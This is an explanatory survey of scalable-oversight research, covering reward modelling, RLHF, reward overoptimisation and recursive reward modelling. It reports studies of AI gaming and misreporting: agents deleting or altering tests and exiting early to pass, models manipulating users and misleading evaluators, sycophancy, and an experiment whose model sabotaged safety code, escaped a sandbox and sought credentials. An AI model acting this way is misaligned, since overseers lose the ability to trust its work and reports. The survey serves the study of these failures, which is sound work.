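# Iterated amplification, debate, reward modelling and sandwiching: the alignment proposals of 2018 to 2022

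## The problem: training AI on work that people cannot judge

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where an unaided person cannot reliably judge the output. For example, hardly anyone can read a plan for a city's transit system and tell whether a much better one exists. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers proposed several ways of training AI systems on such tasks. Most of the researchers worked at the AI laboratories OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic or at Ought, a small research organisation.

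Reward modelling trains one model to predict people's judgements and uses its scores to train another. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people make those judgements. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of a model, and the model then learns to give the combined answer without help. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge. Sandwiching tests such methods on tasks where the model is more capable than the people supervising it but less capable than experts, who check the result.

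### Where the training signal comes from

A machine-learning system learns from a training signal, which can consist of labels, demonstrations or rewards. In supervised learning, the signal is a set of examples with the right answers attached. For instance, a neural network guesses the label of an image, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the correct label more probable. After many thousands of examples, the network also does well on new images. Companies train chatbots partly in this way, on example answers that people have written. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that a network trained on people's answers can smooth out their random errors but cannot overcome their systematic ones.

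Reinforcement learning can train an agent without showing it the right answers. The agent takes an action in an environment, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and acts again. Its policy is the rule that turns everything it has observed and done so far into probabilities for the next action, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. The algorithm has to work out which of many earlier actions led to the reward, but the agent can find behaviour that nobody would have shown it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that no human would have recommended and that changed the course of the game.

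The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to an agent's behaviour. Atari games come with one, the score, but tasks such as answering emails or running a business do not, so somebody has to supply it. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person compared short stretches of an agent's behaviour and said which was better, and the agent learned from those comparisons instead of a score.

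Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, the paper that introduced iterated amplification, sort tasks by where their signal could come from:

| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

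In the first column a computer can check the work, such as by counting the points in a game of Go or confirming that a list of numbers is in order. In the middle column a person either performs the task or judges the attempt. No single person can design a transit system well or understand enough of the design to judge it. A city could build the system and see how it fared over several years, but feedback that slow is nearly useless to an algorithm that learns by repeated trial. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, adds the example of managing every detail of a large computer network's security. Christiano and colleagues knew of no general method for the tasks in the right-hand column.

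Irving and colleagues divide tasks more finely by what people can do. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. There are other tasks they can only judge. For example, they can see whether an oddly built robot has landed a backflip, even though they couldn't steer it through one. The paper compares this gap to the one in computer science between P, the problems for which a computer can quickly find an answer, and NP, those for which it can quickly check one. In still harder tasks, an answer can have a flaw too subtle for a person to detect, even with an explanation.

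### What a convenient proxy does under pressure

Designers who cannot measure what they want usually measure something close to it. Christiano and colleagues treat user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to collect, as a stand-in for the very complicated goal of long-term benefit to society. The two go together under ordinary conditions, since people tend to be pleased with what helps them.

Training a reinforcement learner on user satisfaction favours whatever raises its ratings, and helping people is only one way to raise them. The agent may also pretend to have helped, or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Weak optimisation may never find these strategies, but strong optimisation is more likely to, and training favours deception wherever it earns a higher reward than helping. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.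 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for using bleach, because more cleaning normally uses more bleach. The robot pours the bleach down the drain to earn the reward.

The satisfaction example was only a thought experiment in 2018. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested something close to it by training language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else, which made the problem harder to detect. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, so the result is better evidence that the incentive exists than of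 how often it would lead to manipulation in a real product.

A milder case occurred in a product in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on the 28th. It could act that fast because people can recognise flattery when they read it. They might not notice the flaws in a transit plan optimised to look good until the trains were running.

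### How "scalable oversight" changed its meaning

The term "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where it had a narrower meaning. (The abstract uses "scalable supervision".) Amodei and colleagues had in mind a designer who knows the right objective, or could at least ask a person about any given case, but who cannot practically ask often. Their example is a cleaning robot that should throw away a stray candy wrapper but keep a stray phone. It could ask people in the office whether they had lost anything, but not about every object on the floor. The real objective might be how happy a user would be after examining the result in detail for a few hours. That is too long to spend on each training example, so training relies on signals that are quick to check, such as visible dirt.

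Their main suggestion was semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes, but the researchers evaluate it on all of them, so it has to learn which easily obtained observations predict the reward. As a first experiment, they proposed showing the reward in a random 10% of episodes of a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), which announced the paper, also described the problem as how to use human feedback efficiently. All of this assumes that the user, given the few hours, would get the answer right.

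The 2018 proposals dropped that assumption. Irving and colleagues wrote about flaws that a person cannot see, and Leike and colleagues about domains too complex for people to evaluate directly. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that with artificial general intelligence, oversight becomes a matter of safety rather than data efficiency or human effort, because at some point people can no longer tell whether the system is deceiving them. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand", though they still cited the 2016 paper for the term "scalable oversight".

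The two meanings call for different remedies. A model that learns to predict people's judgements saves time if they judge well but slowly, but if they judge badly, it produces bad judgements faster. Giving people more time does not always help either. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), they can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time. Yet that paper defines scalable oversight by limited resources and bandwidth, much as in 2016, and *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both cost and difficulty under one heading.

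*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates the difficulty of judging AI work from the cost of judging it. It uses "amplified oversight" for techniques that let people establish whether an AI system's action is acceptable, and it treats the cost of doing so for every action as a further problem. It describes reducing this cost by giving routine checks to cheaper AI judges, which will typically be weaker than the systems they check. The proposals of 2018 to 2022 mostly address the difficulty and treat cost as a secondary concern.

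### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

If people cannot supply a good enough signal unaided, one option is for the learner to produce part of it. In 2017 two research groups showed how this could work in board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called their method expert iteration and tried it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The method has two parts. The "expert" is a tree search, a slow procedure that plays out thousands of continuations from the current position and concentrates on the promising ones. The "apprentice" is a neural network that proposes a move at once, with no looking ahead. Anthony and colleagues liken the pair to a human player's analysis and intuition. They work in a cycle:

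1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which yields a stock of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and picks a move.
3. The apprentice learns, by supervised learning, to predict the expert's choices.
4. The expert uses the improved apprentice to decide where to search, which makes it stronger, and the cycle starts over.

In their experiments, the search and the network each helped the other. A network trained to imitate a search of 10,000 simulated games per move played about as well as that search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When they then used the network to guide which moves the search explored, the guided version beat the unguided one in 97% of games. Consulting the network halved the search's speed, but this offset little of the gain from guidance, since doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave it a win rate of only 56%.

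AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, runs on the same principle. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes in a board position and gives out two things: *p*, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, an estimate of the final result, where a win is +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A tree search guided by both returns better move probabilities, *π*. The program plays itself using *π*, and the rules of the game determine the actual result, *z*. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, *θ*, to make this quantity small:

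$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the estimate *v* towards the game's actual result. The second moves the network's own move probabilities towards those produced by the search, and the third keeps the parameters from growing large. AlphaZero started from random play and was given only the rules. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, and it lost none of the 100 games in a match between them. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

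The cycle remains in use; *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies it to language models. Its appeal for alignment was that a fallible learner could improve without a better teacher. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) suggested keeping the cycle but replacing the tree search with another way of calling a model many times to reach a better judgement, such as breaking a question into pieces. This idea became iterated amplification. The debate proposal adopted self-play. Irving and colleagues regard AlphaZero as already being a debate, with the rules of Go as the judge. A novice cannot assess a master's opening move but can count the score once two masters have finished the game.

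Amplification and debate have no equivalent of *z*, the final result of the game, and have to rely on human judgement instead. A game of Go has a winner however badly both sides play, so the network always has a factual result to learn from. A reader raised this point in the comments under Christiano's post, and another participant agreed that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, was better grounded than amplification and more likely to be stable. Christiano and colleagues name the lack of an external objective as the key difference between their method and expert iteration.

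### People and organisations, 2016 to 2022

- June 2016: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- June 2017: Christiano, Amodei, Jan Leike and three co-authors trained agents on human comparisons.
- May 2018: Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all three by now at OpenAI, proposed debate.
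- October 2018: Christiano, Amodei and Buck Shlegeris published the first experiments with iterated amplification.
- November 2018: Leike, David Krueger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, set out reward modelling and its recursive form.
- 2018: Ought described factored cognition, the splitting of a hard problem into small pieces that people can solve separately. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) counts it among debate's close relatives.
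- May 2020: Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared the main contenders for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit.
- 2020: Beth Barnes and Christiano reported on debate in two posts on the AI Alignment Forum, the second of them about arguments whose flaws neither debater can find.
- 2021: Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching.
- November 2022: Samuel Bowman, Jeeyoon Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic, with Amodei and Olah among the co-authors, published a first, simplified sandwiching experiment.

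## Reward modelling: learning what people want from their judgements

A learning agent may need thousands of hours of practice, which is far too much for people to rate in full. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, people judged only a small sample of the agent's behaviour, and a second neural network, the reward model, learned from those judgements to score the rest.

### The training loop

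The method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the total score from the reward model.
2. The program picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour. A person watches both clips and chooses the better one, or answers that they are equally good or impossible to compare.
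3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far.

The researchers asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people found it easier to be consistent that way. Each comparison took a contractor three to five seconds on average. To choose the pairs, the researchers trained several reward models on different samples of the data and showed people the pairs on which those models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

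The reward model gives a score to each moment of a clip. The sum of those scores determines the probability that a person will prefer one clip to the other:

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

Here σ¹ and σ² are the two clips, *o* and *a* are the agent's observation and action at each step *t*, and r̂ is the reward model's score. Suppose the scores add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Then the probability that the person prefers the first is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same probability. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

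Training then makes the following loss small:

$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)} \Big( \mu(1) \log \hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2) \log \hat{P}[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

The label μ records the person's choice, with 1 for the preferred clip and 0 for the other, or a half for each if the person judged them equally good. In the example, the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if they chose the second. An unexpected choice therefore changes the reward model more. People make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random. This lowers the predicted probability of choosing the first clip from 0.73 to about 0.71.

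### What a few hours of feedback could teach

For the robotics and Atari benchmarks, the researchers hid the real reward from the agent and used it only to measure the result. They then gave the feedback themselves to teach three new behaviours that had no reward function.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the real reward |
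| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but often below training on the real score |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900, in under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Learned for much of each episode, with confusion when the background changed |

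The Atari results varied a lot. In Q*bert the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In ordinary Enduro it did better than an agent trained on the real score with a comparable algorithm. The score-trained agent rarely overtook a car by chance, whereas the contractors gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

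People had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the researchers collected it all at the start, the agent moved on to situations that the reward model had never seen. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and the same rally went on endlessly.

### DeepMind's 2018 agenda

Leike and colleagues proposed scaling this method up until it could align agents in general. In their agenda, the reward model learns from the user what the agent should achieve, and the agent learns through reinforcement learning how to achieve it. This separation lets developers check whether a failure comes from the reward model or from the policy, and use a more capable agent without changing the method. The user also doesn't need to know which of the agent's actions produced a good result.

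The agenda's largest claim is that reward modelling would be a "one-stop solution" for all design specification problems, the paper's term for problems in which the agent's incentives differ from the user's intentions. For example, an agent might resist being switched off, cause damage unrelated to its task, or cheat when nobody is watching. Users want none of this, so a correct reward function would penalise all of it.

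Leike and colleagues support the claim with a short existence argument. If any course of behaviour avoids all these problems, there is a reward function that gives reward only for such behaviour, and an agent that maximises it perfectly will behave well. This is true almost by definition, but it leaves open whether anyone could learn that function. They acknowledge that the reward model would have to be large enough to represent it, learn it from a realistic amount of data and apply it correctly to new situations, and that the agent would have to come close to the best policy.

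The agenda therefore depends on the assumption that machine learning can pick up user intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues point out that most people learn what others want, and that neural networks already learn concepts nobody can define precisely, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog. They also assume that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as answering the question, although an explanation would make checking easier.

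The paper presents all this as a set of research questions and says there is no guarantee that pursuing them would achieve alignment. It considers one agent and one user, and leaves aside whose preferences an AI system should follow when people disagree.

It also describes reward gaming, which may be the method's greatest weakness, where an agent exploits errors in the reward model. In an Atari experiment, researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The reward model's scores kept rising while the real game score fell sharply, because the agent had found behaviour that the model overrated. Leike and colleagues distinguish this from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. Super Mario World, for instance, has a flaw that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so in theory an agent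 could give itself a higher score. A more accurate reward model would help against gaming, but tampering calls for more secure software and hardware.

### From summaries to InstructGPT

OpenAI researchers took the method into language models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, chose summaries of Reddit posts, because the automatic measures for summaries agree poorly with human judgement. They began with a model that had learned to imitate summaries written by Reddit users, collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries, and trained a reward model on them. Reinforcement learning then used this reward:

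$$R(x, y) = r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is the reward model's score for summary *y* of post *x*. The second compares the summary's probability under the model in training, π^RL, with its probability under the original imitation model, π^SFT. A summary that has become much more probable loses reward, and β sets the size of the penalty. On average, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the model from its starting point. The penalty keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

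Labellers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the Reddit users 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned by imitation, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from the trained models writing longer summaries, but the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

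The reward model had its own bias towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Otherwise, the model was about as reliable as the labellers. On news articles, which were not in its training data, it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, and labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

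Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds. They used it to turn GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, into InstructGPT:

1. Contractors, about 40 in all, wrote example answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The training set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. A reward model learned to predict the preferred answer in each pair.
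3. Reinforcement learning trained the model on the reward model's scores for its answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, with a KL penalty as before. This step needed no new human labels.

The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT still gave long, hedging answers to simple questions and overlooked false premises.

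The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues note that the model had learned the preferences of a particular group, mainly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them. A separate set of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original contractors did. So the model had not simply learned the quirks of the 40 original contractors, although the new ones came from the same suppliers. The general procedure is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

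### Optimising a reward model too far

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of optimising more strongly against a reward model. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries it scored highest tended to be the ones people liked least. A trivial fault can cause such a failure. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

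Measuring this effect precisely would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with the gold model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the language model's gold score, which the set-up treated as the true reward.

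They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n* sampling, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it is lost. The best-of-*n* curve is a parabola. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β, however high the proxy score has climbed. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

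Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model overoptimised no more than a small one. A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training earlier, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random error cannot easily explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus ordinary noise, choosing the highest-scoring answers would partly mean choosing answers whose noise happened to be positive. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall. So either the noise had an unusual distribution or the language model had moved towards answers that the proxy systematically overrated.

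More data helps surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence that training allows. Raising *K* well above log *M* therefore brings no further improvement and risks making the model worse. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so a thousand times as much labelling allows only about 41% more improvement. The formula comes from a simplified model of the problem, but it fitted the experiments closely.

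### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task, and it can happen without a learned reward model. Developers also train language models on rewards from automatic checks, especially in programming. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains how developers build such tasks from public software projects. The agent receives an old version of a project and a description of a bug, and the reward comes from running hidden tests on its repair. Agents have passed by deleting or changing the tests, by writing code that handles only the tested inputs, or by making the program exit early with a signal that it succeeded. They can also look for the official repair, which may still be in the copy of the project.

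Reinforcement learning seems to make reward hacking more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models on the same tasks, and R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often than V3. Models also hack rewards on tasks they weren't trained on. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading language models in small grid worlds that DeepMind designed in 2017, each with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. The models earned high visible rewards but did poorly on the hidden objectives, and further reinforcement learning did not correct this.

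Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely between tests. In late 2026 the security company Gray Swan ran leading models through 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In CheatBench, a test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, researchers left a file with the answer where the model could find it. According to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, an OpenAI model called Astra also had the lowest rate in that test, at 48.2%. The instructions did not forbid using the file, so some of what CheatBench counts as cheating may be a reasonable reading of the task.

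In 2025, the first of two Anthropic experiments examined whether learning to hack rewards leads to other misbehaviour. Researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model also began to deceive people and tried to sabotage code for the safety study itself. RLHF improved its behaviour in chat but not in programming. Telling the model during training that hacking was allowed worked better. It still learned to hack, but it misbehaved much less in other ways.

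In August 2026 Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude, the company's language model, on the most flawed environments they could find. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a narrower effect this time. The model cheated on graded tasks, but elsewhere it refused harmful requests as reliably as the ordinary version, unless the prompt made clear that someone would grade the answer. Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026) adds that in simulated cybersecurity tests the model broke out of an isolated environment and tried to obtain credentials. Researchers designed both experiments to produce hacking, so the results are weak evidence of how often it arises by accident. They suggest that a developer who tested only ordinary conversation could miss the hacking.

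### The evaluator's mistakes

A better reward model or a stricter test would prevent many of these failures. Neither helps when the human judgements are wrong, because the reward model learns those mistakes too. The gold-model experiments cannot show this problem, since the gold model is never wrong.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgements of a model's work with the correct results, which the researchers knew. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, students with programming experience had ten minutes to check a program, and they could write tests and run the program.

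After RLHF, people approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more often correct. The models had become better at getting wrong answers accepted, though nobody had trained them to mislead. When the reward model was trained on general chat preferences, evaluators took 70.2% of wrong answers for correct, up from 46.7%. In programming, the share rose by 18 points. Some answers used cherry-picked or invented evidence, and some faulty programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

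The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had little time. Longer checks would catch some of these errors. But one of the reward models was trained on judgements from people who had no time limit, and training with it still raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%. Removing such errors requires better judgements, for example by giving people AI assistants to help them evaluate.

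## Recursive reward modelling: training assistants to help people evaluate

In recursive reward modelling, people first use their judgements to train AI assistants, then use the assistants to help them judge a more capable system. Leike and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 for work that nobody can assess unaided. For example, machine code may be too technical, a company's computer network may be too complex, and a new gene's effects on an ecosystem may appear only much later.

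### How the recursion works

The procedure trains a series of agents, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on:

1. The user trains A₁ by ordinary reward modelling, on a task simple enough to judge without help.
2. A₁ helps the user judge A₂'s work on a harder task. A reward model learns from these assisted judgements and supplies the rewards for A₂.
3. A₂ helps the user judge A₃, and each later agent helps with the next.

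An assistant can summarise large amounts of data, supply background information, solve a sub-problem the user has set, or interpret the inner workings of the agent being trained. In practice, developers might train all the agents together or use copies of one model in every role.

One of the paper's examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A user who had to read every draft in full could give very little feedback, so the user splits the evaluation into parts. An assistant summarises the plot, checks spelling and grammar, describes how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, and each involves writing far less than a novel, so reward modelling can train the assistant to do them. The user then judges a draft from the assistant's reports, and these judgements train the writing agent's reward model.

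The parts of the evaluation have to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the story contradicts itself, the novelist agent isn't rewarded for keeping it consistent. In slides on the method, Leike (2019) splits the judgement of a research paper into whether it is well written, whether it is novel, and whether its experiments and proofs are correct, then ends the list with an ellipsis. The 2018 paper suggests using one agent to propose how to split the evaluation and another to look for aspects that the proposal has left out.

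Leike gave a simpler case in the comments under *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), a forum post announcing the paper. One agent proposes a plan and a second names the plan's largest weakness. The person doesn't have to search the plan for flaws, only to decide whether that weakness is real and how serious it is, and judge the plan accordingly. The second agent does well if it names a serious weakness, and the first does well if its plan has none. Leike noted the similarity to debate.

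He was answering a reader who had imagined an agent splitting up the task itself, such as calculating 1+2+3+4 by first adding 1+2 and 3+4. In recursive reward modelling, the main agent does the whole task and only the evaluation is split up.

### Whether evaluating is easier than producing

Like ordinary reward modelling, the method assumes that many results are easier to evaluate than to produce, meaning that evaluation can take less labour or fewer insights. Leike and colleagues give the examples of peer review and finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known algorithms can take exponentially long to find such a route, but checking a proposed one is quick. In peer review, scientists routinely assess papers that took far more work to write.

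Recursion requires the evaluation to get simpler at each level: helping to evaluate a task has to be simpler than the task, and evaluating that help has to be simpler again. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warn that some questions may be circular. Asking how to solve climate change leads to complex economic questions, which may in turn require predictions about the effects of climate change.

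Leike and colleagues concede that yes-or-no questions are an exception. This matters here because many evaluations end in such a question, such as whether a plan is safe or a program works. They suggest asking for an explanation as well.

The reply works better when the assistant reports a flaw than when it reports none. If an assistant finds a security hole in a program, it can point to the line for a programmer to check, but if it reports no hole, the programmer has to trust that it searched everywhere. Explanations can also mislead, as they did in the 2024 experiments in which RLHF made models better at defending wrong answers. Asking for an explanation therefore helps only if people can tell a sound one from one that is merely persuasive.

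### How errors could build up

The user does a smaller share of the evaluation at each level and relies more on the assistants. Leike and colleagues compare this arrangement to a company in which every manager assesses only the people directly below, with help from other teams. Such a company can do work that no single person in it could assess, if its employees are very competent.

In recursive reward modelling, an assistant's mistakes might cause larger mistakes in the next agent. Suppose 1% of the first agent's judgements are wrong and the error rate doubles at each level, reaching 32% after five more levels. If each level instead corrects half the errors it inherits and adds 1% of its own, the rate never goes above 2%. The method could work in the second case but not in the first.

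The paper proposes damping errors by using several agents together, called an ensemble, and by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. If errors stay within bounds and reward modelling succeeds at each level, the argument for the whole series resembles a proof by induction, because the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent helps to produce another. But an ensemble catches only the mistakes that its members do not share. The paper also suggests using copies of one model, which would probably share many mistakes.

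### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues, a team at OpenAI that included Leike, tested the first level of the method on summaries that covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Contractors wrote questions and summaries for more than 2,000 stories, encyclopaedia entries and web articles. They also criticised summaries written by a language model and judged whether the model's own criticisms were valid. For example, one summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the kingdom was in a video game. The model learned all these tasks by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

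In the main experiment, contractors had to find as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight criticisms from the model. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, or from people who had planted a flaw that was hard to spot.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which contractors found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
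| Average rating of those summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid, according to the author of the misleading summary | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Overall, contractors found about 50% more flaws with help. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, so they weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and most concerned something the summary had left out, although contractors found more serious flaws too.

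The task was not very hard, since contractors needed at most about ten minutes for a summary. Saunders and colleagues warn that the result might not carry over to harder tasks, where people most need help. They also showed that assistance changes people's judgements, but did not take the next step of training a better summariser on those judgements.

### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

An assistant of this kind is useful only if it can put what it has detected into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities of the same model on a common scale, the quality of the answers that each ability yields:

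- Generating: the model writes one answer.
- Recognising: the model writes two answers, estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw, and keeps the better one.
- Explaining: the model writes two answers and a criticism of each. A person judges how serious the criticisms are, and the answer with the less serious criticism wins.

Both ways of choosing generally improved on a single answer. For summaries, recognising worked better than explaining, and the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. The models seemed to have information about flaws that their criticisms left out. Recognising also worked better on a logic puzzle that involves finding true-or-false values to satisfy a list of conditions. Explaining worked better for adding six-digit numbers and answering multiple-choice reading questions.

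Some of the gap may have a harmless cause. A model might recognise the writing style of a contractor whose summaries tend to be poor and mark those summaries down without detecting any particular flaw. The comparison also slightly favours explaining, because a person checks each criticism and can discard a bad guess.

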